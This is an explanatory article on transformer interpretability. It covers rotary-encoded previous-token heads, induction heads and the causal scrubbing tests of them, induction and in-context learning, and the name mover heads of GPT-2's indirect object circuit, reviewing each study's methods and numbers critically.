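Llama, Gemma, Qwen and many other recent models encode token positions with rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a two-dimensional vector, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own rate θ. In the standard version, the rates range from 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token down to roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token.

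Take a head with a single pair, and suppose that every token has the same query and the same key, with the query pointing φ radians behind the key. RoPE turns the query at position i by iθ and the key at position j by jθ, so the angle between them becomes (i − j)θ − φ. If d is the distance i − j and A is the product of the two arrows' lengths, their dot product is

score = A cos(dθ − φ)

The score now depends only on distance. When θ and φ are both 1, it is highest at d = 1, the previous token. The current token and the token two back both score 0.54A. With A = 10, the previous token gets about 99 times as much attention as either of them.

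One pair is not enough, because the cosine repeats every 6.28 tokens. The token seven back scores 0.96A, so with A = 10 it gets two-thirds as much attention as the previous token. A second pair with θ and φ both equal to 0.5 fixes this. It also peaks at d = 1, but it contributes −0.99A at d = 7 and almost cancels the first pair there. Real heads have many pairs (64 in Llama3-8B, 128 in Gemma 7B), and the score is the sum

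Σ A_l cos(θ_l d − φ_l)

over all of them. For a previous-token head, the cosines have to agree at distance 1 and partly cancel elsewhere. The slowest pairs hardly help, since they turn so little from one token to the next. Barbero and colleagues found that the positional heads in Gemma 7B mostly use the fastest pairs, and suspect that the slow ones carry information about meaning. Urrutia (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, also reports a strong correspondence between a head's behaviour and the rates it uses.

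### How constant the queries and keys are

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, examined whether real heads have nearly constant queries and keys. They searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for "slash patterns", stripes in the attention matrix at a fixed distance from the diagonal. A previous-token head has its stripe at distance 1. They measured average attention along each stripe on 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens, and again on prompts of random tokens.

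They took the queries and keys before rotation and computed what share of their total squared length lies along the single strongest direction. This share is 1 if all the vectors are multiples of one vector (rank-one). The table gives their results for six of the strongest previous-token heads. L0H7 means head 7 in layer 0, counting from zero.

| Head | Attention to previous token, real text | Same, random tokens | Query share | Key share | Real text, six fast pairs unrotated |
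|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.888 | 0.942 | 0.043 |
| Gemma L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.282 |
| Llama L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.957 | 0.860 | 0.114 |
| Llama L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.965 | 0.788 | 0.077 |
| Qwen L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.712 | 0.114 |
| Qwen L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.912 | 0.999 | 0.120 |

Only Gemma's L0H7 comes close to having ones just below the diagonal. On real text, the best previous-token head in Llama sends 44% of its attention to tokens other than the previous one. Cheng and colleagues set a low threshold for a stripe, an average attention of 0.1, and some heads meet it at several distances. Gemma's L0H1 meets it at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, so "recent tokens" would describe the head better than "the previous token".

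The queries and keys are much more uniform than the residual vectors they come from. In Gemma's L0H7, two directions account for 95% of the squared size of the queries, and two account for 95% of that of the keys, while it takes 180 directions to account for 95% of that of the incoming vectors. In each model, either the query share or the key share averages above 0.9 across the heads with short-distance stripes.

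But the cosine formula requires both the query and the keys to be constant. If the query is fixed and the keys vary, the score still depends on which token is at position j. Rank-one vectors could also differ in length, but Cheng and colleagues found little such variation. A share of 0.9 can make vectors seem closer to rank-one than they are, because it refers to squared lengths. At that share, the part of a typical vector off the main direction is a third as long as the part along it. For the keys of Qwen's L21H15, whose share is 0.712, it is 64% as long. As in the diag(10, 1) example, the share does not show whether the leftover part affects where the head attends.

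The random-token prompts are more informative. Cheng and colleagues conclude from them that the stripes are intrinsic to the model and do not depend on the meaning of the text. The stripes do persist on random tokens, but if the queries and keys were really constant, the two attention columns would be equal. L19H13's attention to the previous token doubles on random tokens, which suggests that on real text much of it goes to other tokens because of the words' content. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that clearly combines position and content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start-of-text marker.

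### Where the uniformity comes from

The uniformity has to come from the combination of the incoming vectors and the query and key weights, since neither is close to rank-one on its own. Cheng and colleagues traced it in the first layer, where the incoming vectors are just token embeddings. In Gemma and Llama, these embeddings lie roughly on a cone, meaning that they differ but all make a similar angle with one axis. The heads' weights pass on the shared component along that axis much more strongly than the differences between tokens. In Qwen, large constant vectors (biases) added to the queries and keys have a similar effect. This explanation may not apply to heads such as Llama's L14H26, whose input has already passed through 14 layers.

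Cheng and colleagues also tested the role of rotation directly. They divided the pairs into fast, medium and slow groups, left six pairs from one group unrotated, and recomputed the attention. For Gemma's L0H7, leaving fast pairs unrotated cut attention to the previous token from 0.904 to 0.043, while leaving medium or slow pairs unrotated only reduced it to 0.902. Most of the other strong heads showed the same contrast, but L19H13's attention fell from 0.364 to 0.282 whichever group they chose. This identical drop is hard to attribute to any particular rate of rotation, and the cosine account does not predict it.

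These tests concern attention patterns, but Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment on the models' output. They removed the weaker directions from query and key weights wherever a few directions seemed to suffice, then tested the models on LongBench, a set of 21 tasks with long inputs. Removing 5.9% of Llama's query and key parameters lowered its average score from 38.6 to 38.0. Its score on code fell from 49.3 to 36.0, but gains on other kinds of task mostly offset this drop. The trimmed matrices belonged to all kinds of heads and could keep up to 32 directions, so the experiment does not test the rank-one account of previous-token heads.

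### The same pattern without the same mechanism

GPT-2 has previous-token heads but does not rotate queries and keys by position, as RoPE does. Instead, it learns a vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) compared the QK circuits of previous-token heads in seven models, three with RoPE and four without, by measuring how much of each QK matrix's eigenvalues is imaginary, since a matrix that rotates vectors has complex eigenvalues and a symmetric one has only real eigenvalues.

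The five strongest previous-token heads typically ranked between the 79th and 89th percentiles of their own model on this measure in the RoPE models, and between the 14th and 26th in the other four. Li's explanation for the models with learned positions is that a head can match the position vectors of neighbouring tokens, much as it would match similar words. The current token's position would match itself even better, so such a head also needs a way to avoid attending to the current token.

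Even with RoPE, more than one solution is possible. The cosine in the score splits into two terms:

cos(dθ − φ) = cos φ cos(dθ) + sin φ sin(dθ)

The cosine term is the same for a token d places back and a token d places ahead, and only the sine term distinguishes the two directions. Li trained small two-layer RoPE models with a penalty that drove the sine terms to zero. These models took about 1.4 times as long to form the circuit but reached the same performance, and the previous-token head's score still peaked one token back. By symmetry, the score must have an equal peak one token ahead, but this has no effect because the model cannot attend to later tokens.

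"It looks one token back" can therefore accurately describe a head's attention without explaining how the head finds the previous token. Predicting how the head behaves on unusual text requires knowing the mechanism. A head that avoids the current token by giving low scores to anything resembling it might fail on "had had", where the previous token is the same word. A rotary head with constant queries and keys would still attend to the previous token, because its scores depend only on relative position.

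### One behaviour in several heads

Thirty-nine heads in Gemma-7B, including six of the 16 in its first layer, have a stripe at distance 1 by the standard of Cheng and colleagues. Each head might find the previous token independently, or several might share a mechanism. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of sharing in a RoPE model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters.

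Like SVD, Bushnaq and colleagues' method splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, but it can produce more of them than the matrix's rank. It trains the pieces according to their effect on the model's output rather than choosing them by size. A separate network estimates which pieces are necessary at each token. Training reduces that number while keeping the model's predictions close to the original when the other pieces are partly or wholly ablated. The ablations include random combinations and combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. A remainder term, which training keeps small, makes the pieces add up exactly to the original matrix.

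The six heads of a layer share one large query matrix and one large key matrix, with a block of rows for each head, so a single piece can contribute to the queries or keys of all six. In layer 1, the second layer of the model, Bushnaq and colleagues identified a query piece that the model needs on 97% of tokens and a key piece that it needs on nearly 100%. These look much like the constant query and constant key in the cosine formula. Together they raise attention scores most at short distances in several heads, and the effect is strongest in L1H1, which an analyst would normally label the previous-token head.

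Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by ablation. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been high, while removing any other query piece in the layer made no visible difference. But the same query piece also combines with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words, and together they direct attention to earlier syntactic boundaries. Ablating the query piece disrupts both behaviours. For a more specific check, they subtracted from the attention scores only what the query piece and the first key piece contribute together. On the example prompts, this also eliminated attention to recent tokens across the heads.

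L1H1 gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and the search for syntax boundaries accounts for part of the rest. The label is too narrow because this head does other things and previous-token attention also occurs in other heads. The pair of pieces better describes where the layer attends.

The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the decomposition. The original model has a loss of 2.71. Using all the pieces without the remainder gives a loss of 2.72, but using only the pieces marked as needed at each token raises it to 2.94. Ablations optimised for 20 steps to damage the output produce a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, which rises to 25 after 160 steps. Ablating the wrong combination of pieces that the method marks as unnecessary can therefore still wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that a piece having weight in several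 heads is weak evidence by itself, so the ablations are important.

Other behaviours may be less widely shared. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that about 25% of the attention units found by a different method are spread over several heads.

If several heads in a layer all attend to the previous token, they might copy the same information or different parts of it. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that each head's OV circuit reads and writes. The heads' reading directions overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less, and their writing directions about as much or slightly more. Even random subspaces overlap, since a 128-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional stream captures, on average, a sixth of the squared length of a random vector. These measurements support a weaker claim than the paper's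 description of "non-overlapping subspaces", and Bushnaq and colleagues themselves call the effects very weak. The heads do not seem to be duplicates, but there is little sign that they divide the information neatly between them.

Li's ablations in larger models show that heads with similar attention patterns can differ greatly in importance. Li removed the sine terms from one head at a time and measured the loss on an induction task, where the model has to continue a sequence that appeared earlier. In Llama-3-8B, removing them from L14H26 raised the loss from 0.30 to 0.91. Two Pythia models also each had one previous-token head with a large effect, which raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in one model and from 0.56 to 1.11 in the other. Removing the terms from other heads with previous-token scores above 0.5 had almost no effect. Li suggests that these heads are redundant, so others compensate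 when one is ablated. They might instead pass on information that induction does not use. Attention patterns alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because two heads can attend to the same token and copy different information from it.

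## Induction heads

Induction heads combine copying with previous-token attention. They continue patterns from earlier in the text. After [A][B] … [A], an induction head raises the logit of [B]. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If "Mr Dursley" appears early in a story and the text later reaches "Mrs Durs", an induction head promotes "ley".

### The textbook account

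Elhage and colleagues found these heads in two-layer attention-only models and worked out how they operate. The simplest version needs one head in each layer:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the first "ley" attends to "urs" and adds a vector identifying "urs" to the residual stream at "ley".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "urs". Its key at the first "ley" contains the vector from step 1, which matches the query, so the head attends to "ley".
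3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

If i is the position of the second "urs" and j the position of the first "ley", the match comes from this part of the attention score:

x_iᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev x_(j−1)

W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV^prev to the previous-token head. The product is large when the tokens at i and j−1 are the same. A one-layer model cannot make this comparison because its key at j contains only the token at j and its position.

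The rule works for any A and B, whereas a skip-trigram table needs a separate entry for every combination. An induction head can therefore continue even a repeated string of random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses such strings to define induction heads by their behaviour. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

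*Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that the term now has two definitions, one based on a mechanism in small models and one based on behaviour. A head in a large model can meet the behavioural definition without following the three steps above.

### Replacing the attention patterns

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tested the account on two-layer attention-only models and reported the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much loss this recovered relative to ablating the head.

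For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, Scherlis used a pattern that attends only to exact [A][B] … [A] matches and to the first token of the text, which recovered about 65%. The real heads also respond to longer matches of the form [A][B][C] … [A][B]. Adding these to the idealised pattern recovered another 10%.

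These results support the account of where the two heads attend, and the support is stronger for the previous-token head. They do not test how the induction head finds the match, because the idealised pattern comes from comparing the tokens directly. They also do not test what the heads write. Scherlis reports separately that the induction head's OV circuit copies tokens, with some fuzzy matching between words of similar meaning.

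### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published later in 2022, describes a way to test the intermediate steps as well. A researcher states a hypothesis about which parts of the model matter for a behaviour and what information each contributes. The method then replaces internal values with values from other inputs wherever the hypothesis allows it. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

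Some values should not matter under the hypothesis, so their replacements can come from any input. Others should matter only because they encode a particular fact, so their replacements have to come from inputs where that fact is the same. For instance, if a component supposedly encodes only whether a number is greater than 3, its value for 5 can replace its value for 8.

A component may matter for one later step but not another. Causal scrubbing therefore treats every path through the network separately, as if each had its own copy of the input. For example, an induction head's keys can be computed using the first-layer heads' output on the real text, while its queries use their output on another text.

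Redwood Research prefers this kind of resampling to zero or mean ablation because the replacement values vary as they normally would but carry no information about the current input.

### Testing the three steps

The team applied the method to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. It used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads (the first number is the layer, counting from zero). It measured the loss only after tokens for which repeating the earlier continuation tends to predict the next token better than bigram statistics do. It included these cases whether or not the repetition was correct, so the test also covered how the heads determine when to repeat.

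The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these predictions. Resample-ablating both induction heads raised the loss to 0.213, so an account that leaves the model with loss L recovers (0.213 − L) / 0.053 of the difference. The effect to explain is fairly small, since ablating the heads lowers the geometric mean probability of the right token from about 85% to 81%.

The textbook account makes a separate prediction for each of the induction heads' three inputs:

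- **Queries** should depend only on the embedding of the current token. Resampling everything else that enters them left a score of 51%.
- **Keys** should depend only on what the previous-token head reads from the previous position. For this test, the team also took that head's attention pattern from the other text. The score was 79%.
- **Values** should depend only on the embedding of the attended token, with no contribution from the first layer. The score was 90%.

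The score was 35% with all three restrictions in place, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Some researchers on the Olsson et al. paper had guessed roughly this result when the Redwood team described the experiment to them, so they evidently knew that the three steps left a lot out.

### Four refinements and a fifth

The team then relaxed the account in stages.

Many first-layer heads attend substantially to the current token, so they add a predictable transformation of that token to the residual stream. The team let the induction heads use this information about the current token in their queries and values, and about the previous token in their keys. The first-layer heads' attention patterns still came from another text, so the induction heads could not rely on how those patterns vary with context. The joint score rose to 62%.

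The next approximation let the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens. This allows longer matches, such as "D" followed by "urs" in both places, which are stronger evidence of a repetition than "urs" alone. The joint score rose to 76%.

Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. For example, head 0.2 attends from "Democratic" to all earlier occurrences of the word. An attention pattern borrowed from another text would make the head attend to unrelated words. Letting these three heads and the previous-token head use their real attention when supplying queries and keys raised the joint score to 91%.

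**Repeated tokens treated as the current token.** The account that scored 91% was vaguer, because it allowed the four heads to attend in any way. Attending to several copies of "Democratic" produces the same output as attending to one, since first-layer heads read only token embeddings and the positional information in this model does not enter the values. The team therefore went back to borrowed patterns for the previous-token head and treated the other three heads as if they always attended to the current token. The score fell to 86%, but the account made more definite predictions.

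The team reports both 86% and 89%. The higher figure includes a fifth refinement, which deals with exceptions in the previous-token head. For instance, in "I've", the head at "ve" skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The head also behaves differently after "a" or "an", and when the current token is "to" or a full stop. To handle these exceptions, the team sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and swapped attention patterns only within each group.

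| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All three | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Longer matches | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Real attention in four heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Repeated tokens treated as current | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| Exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

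The last column is calculated from the team's figures and does not appear in its results. In every row, the product of the three separate scores is within two percentage points of the joint score. This would be expected if an error in the queries removed a fixed share of the heads' benefit, regardless of any errors in the keys and values. The errors in the three parts are therefore enough to explain the 35%. An account must also be very accurate in each part to do well overall, since three parts at 90% would give a joint score of only 73%. But the rows share several numbers and all come from one small model, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

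### Why the two tests disagree

The idealised attention patterns scored 99% and 65%, while the textbook account scored 35% under causal scrubbing. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because Scherlis measured each head against its own ablation, possibly on different text. The tests also differ, because replacing a pattern tests whether the head attends where the account predicts, while causal scrubbing tests whether the model can still find the right position using only the information the account allows.

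Because of the queries, an account can pass the test with an idealised attention pattern but fail scrubbing. At "urs", several first-layer heads attend to the current token and write further information about it, which the induction heads probably use along with the embedding. During scrubbing, that information comes from another text, where the current token might be "table". The query then mixes information about "urs" and "table", and may match the wrong key. An idealised attention pattern avoids this error because it bypasses the query.

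The two tests also treat the previous-token head differently. The idealised pattern gives the previous token a weight of exactly 1. Causal scrubbing uses the head's pattern from another text, where the head may attend to something else, and also removes the other first-layer heads from the keys. The description "attends to the previous token" can therefore score 99% with the idealised pattern, while the account of the keys scores 79% under causal scrubbing.

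Both tests suggest that the description omits longer matches. Including them raised Scherlis's score by 10 percentage points and the joint score under causal scrubbing by 14.

One of the developers of causal scrubbing later wrote in a review that the results showed induction heads are "not the simple circuit which many people claimed". The developer also doubted that researchers would ever produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy ones, and said that the negative results had led the team to give up interpretability research. The 35% score supports the claim that induction heads are not a simple circuit. The later scores are less bleak, since the team reached 86% by adding to the textbook account without abandoning its basic steps. But the additions made the description several times longer, even in a model with 16 heads.

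### What "loss recovered" can hide

A different Redwood Research experiment, on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced, shows how far a poor baseline can inflate loss recovered. The team's most detailed account of the model scored 72%, on a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss of 0.0003 and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels, 4.30. The baseline loss is so high because the model is extremely confident, and confident wrong answers produce a high loss.

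The account that scored 72% had a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so always predicting a 26% chance of balance gives a loss of 0.573, which would score 87% on the same scale. The team later acknowledged that its account did worse than this constant guess and that it should have included the comparison. But it argued that the altered model was overconfident but still informative, so its outputs would probably beat the constant guess if they were rescaled.

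The induction scores do not have this problem in the same form, because their baseline removes only the two induction heads and leaves the rest of the model working. But they share the weakness of comparing average losses, which lets errors on different tokens cancel out. Suppose the original model has losses of 1 and 3 on two tokens, and the altered model has losses of 3 and 1. Both average 2, so the score is 100% even though the altered model's loss doesn't match the original's on either token. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, built artificial examples in which false hypotheses recovered the full loss in this way.

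In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) avoided such cancellation by averaging the absolute change in loss at each token. They appear to have used the same two-layer model, with the same previous-token and induction heads, but they tested it on all tokens. In one of their examples, the song lyric "I missed you so bad / I missed you so", the model predicts "much" after the first "so" and correctly predicts "bad" after the second.

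By this stricter measure, a version of the textbook account scored 48.7% for queries, 53.3% for keys, 64.1% for values and 28.2% for all three together. Letting other first-layer heads pass on information about individual tokens raised the joint score to 48.6%. The scores for queries and values improved greatly, but the score for keys reached only 55.8%, which suggests that the induction heads use tokens further back than the previous one.

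The product rule also fails here. Multiplying the separate scores predicts 17% and 35%, well below the actual 28.2% and 48.6%. This may be because two errors can push the loss at the same token in opposite directions and partly cancel. The close agreement in the earlier table may therefore depend on using average losses and selected tokens.

A stricter measure is not always better. In a discussion of the paper by Scheurer and colleagues, one of the developers of causal scrubbing objected to KL divergence because it also counts irrelevant variation such as random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar objection. But predicting individual outputs would require a token-by-token comparison.

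Causal scrubbing can also miss errors even when nothing cancels between tokens. Redwood Research describes a heuristic that other components suppress when it does not apply. On inputs where it does apply, the suppression only hurts performance, so an account that omits the suppressing components may appear to explain more than it does. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two calculations that always give the same result. Scheurer and colleagues built a system that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y, and tested the hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y. The two checks are equivalent for positive numbers, so the hypothesis passed perfectly even though it described the wrong steps.

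### Fuzzy matching in larger models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in larger models also complete looser patterns, where the earlier tokens only resemble the current ones. *HeadVis* (2026), by Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a detailed example from Claude Haiku 3.5. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One head attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream".

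Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the residual stream that tend to have a recognisable meaning. A query feature for the "-ea" sound at the end of a line matched a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then promoted another line break, as a literal induction head would.

In this head, only the matching is fuzzy. Other heads match words across languages, pairs of antonyms, or words for relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle". The usual prefix-matching score counts only identical tokens, so a list of the highest-scoring heads can leave out heads that perform induction on meaning or sound.

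### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues also hypothesized, more broadly, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text in its prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. They measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this measure improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads appeared.

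In small attention-only models, ablations gave strong evidence that induction heads caused most of the improvement. For large models, Olsson and colleagues described their evidence as correlational and of medium strength, since other abilities could have emerged at the same time.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked all the heads in each model by prefix matching on repeated random tokens, then mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

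The models had to classify examples with the arbitrary labels "Foo" and "Bar" after seeing labelled examples in the prompt. In the repetition task, "X H X H" was Foo and a random sequence was Bar. In a word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal belonged to one class and a piece of furniture followed by a profession to the other. Without examples, accuracy was about 50%. With ten examples, it was as follows:

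| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Pattern blocked in the same heads | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 86.9% |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% | 94.6% |

The repetition task may exaggerate the heads' role in learning from examples. Heads that detect repeated tokens could be necessary for recognising "X H X H", even if other heads learn which label goes with it. The word-pair task does not have this problem, and ablating 1% of heads had much less effect there. Ablating 3% reduced Llama's accuracy on word pairs to 69.4%, compared with 98.3% when random heads were ablated, so the heads seem to matter for more than spotting repeated letters.

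The column for blocked patterns comes from a more selective test, in which Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. In the repetition task, this meant blocking attention to labels, line breaks and colons. The damage was close to that from ablating the heads, which suggests that most of their contribution comes from attending to these positions, though the test does not show that the heads find them through the standard induction mechanism.

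Induction heads also mattered in ordinary language tasks. When Llama had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, ablating the top 1% of heads removed 63.8% of the improvement from seeing ten examples instead of none, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. Crosbie and Shutova note that their ablations cannot rule out other mechanisms for in-context learning.

In all these tasks the right label usually appears in the prompt, so a model can copy it from a suitable example. Other tasks require an answer that is not in the prompt. For example, a prompt might pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then give Egypt, for which the right answer is "Cairo". In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could learn such tasks if its training gave it little reason to copy.

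Two models with 1 billion parameters were trained on the same text. For one of them, called Hapax, a token was left out of the training loss whenever it and the token before it had appeared together earlier in the text. This removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss, though they stayed in the model's input. Hapax had 66% lower accuracy than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in Hapax.

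Having fewer training targets does not by itself explain the drop. Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens, chosen at random. It continued random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, close to the ordinary model's 93.7%, while Hapax reached 13.3% after the same number of steps.

On 34 tasks that require more than copying from the prompt, Hapax averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one can still appear among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded these cases, Hapax averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ordinary model might have scored lower because its copying heads promoted wrong answers from the examples, which would be less of a problem in Hapax, and not because Hapax learned the tasks better.

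The largest change was in three tasks that involve whole sentences. The ordinary model scored 39.2% with the usual prompts but only 4.7% when the right answer did not appear in the examples, so much of its apparent success had come from copying labels. This helps reconcile the results with those of Crosbie and Shutova, whose classification tasks reward such copying.

The experiment also casts doubt on the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used. By that measure, Hapax got worse at in-context learning during training, even though it learned the tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues restricted the measure to tokens that literal copying could not predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The original measure therefore seems to measure mostly the ability to repeat text.

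Hapax still copies to some extent, and the main comparison uses one training run per model. A stricter version, which also excluded tokens similar to earlier ones, reduced copying accuracy by 89%. When the answer was absent from the examples, this version and the ordinary model differed significantly on 26 tasks, and the stricter version did better on 16 of them. These models show that such abilities can develop with little induction, but an ordinary model might still use its induction heads for the same tasks. Function-vector heads, which carry information about what task the examples demonstrate, are at least as plausible a source. Hapax developed these heads, and they mattered for its performance. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt had already found that ablating function-vector heads in ordinary models harms in-context learning more than ablating induction heads does.

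## Name mover heads in the indirect object task

The three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small are among the most closely studied copying heads. They help the model complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification and traced it to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Miller and colleagues describe this circuit as the most studied in any language model.

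Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names. The two names can first appear in either order. The example above has the order BABA, where A is the correct name and B is the other name. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the order ABBA. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

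### The circuit

The circuit finds the right name by ruling out the one that occurs twice:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads and induction heads register that the name has appeared before.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John" and write information that steers the name movers away from John.
3. Also at "to", the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

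The other heads are backup name movers, two negative heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to, and previous-token heads, which the induction heads depend on. The circuit includes each head only at certain positions, for a total of 1.1% of all head-position pairs. It covers only attention and leaves all the MLPs in place. The MLPs also affect the result, since the logit difference fell to −1.1 when Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP after the first.

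*Interpretability in the Wild* found the name movers by working back from the output. For each head, it replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a prompt with three unrelated names. The replacement lowered the logit difference most for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

### What the name movers copy and where they attend

The copy score tests whether a head copies whatever name it attends to. It takes four steps:

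1. Take the residual vector at a name's position after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's W_OV, as if the head gave the name its full attention.
3. Apply the final normalisation and W_U to get logits.
4. Count a success if the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

The score is the share of successes over 1,000 samples. All three name movers score above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%.

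As with Elhelo and Geva's later rank test, a head can pass this test even if it raises some other token more than the name. The test also uses a vector from the first layer, but the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, after many components have altered the residual stream. Wang and colleagues therefore also examined the heads in the running model. Over 500 prompts, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

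On average, the name movers give 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. To see what guides this attention, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered prompts. They separated two signals, one identifying the repeated name and the other indicating where it first appeared. When both signals pointed to the wrong name, the name movers attended to "John" and copied it. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary. Reversing only the position signal gave a difference of −0.99, while making only the name signal uninformative gave 2.45.

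A simple formula fits all six combinations they tried, with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1 if the name signal is right, 0 if it is uninformative and −1 if it is reversed. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the name signal.

These experiments support both halves of the description, but only on this task. The name movers also tend to promote the correct next token in repeated strings of random tokens, so "name mover" describes only what these heads do in one kind of sentence.

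### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. They defined F(C) as the mean logit difference when they mean-ablate every head outside the circuit C, and F(M) as the same quantity for the whole model M. They took the ablation averages from prompts with three different names in the same templates, so the averages preserve the information that a name should come next but not which name.

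Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits and either one is enough to produce the answer. An account of only one of them would have perfect faithfulness. **Completeness** therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit,

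|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example, removing the known sub-circuit leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still succeeds.

There are too many subsets to try them all. The differences were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But adding heads to K one by one to make the difference as large as possible produced subsets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

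**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head v, there should be some set K such that removing v changes the result once K has gone:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head passed the test, with a change of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This threshold is low, and because the test uses the absolute value of the change, a head can pass even if removing it raises the logit difference. After heads 9.9 and 10.0 had been removed, removing the third name mover, 9.6, raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Under this test, the increase counts as evidence that 9.6 matters, but it doesn't support the claim that 9.6 helps produce the right name.

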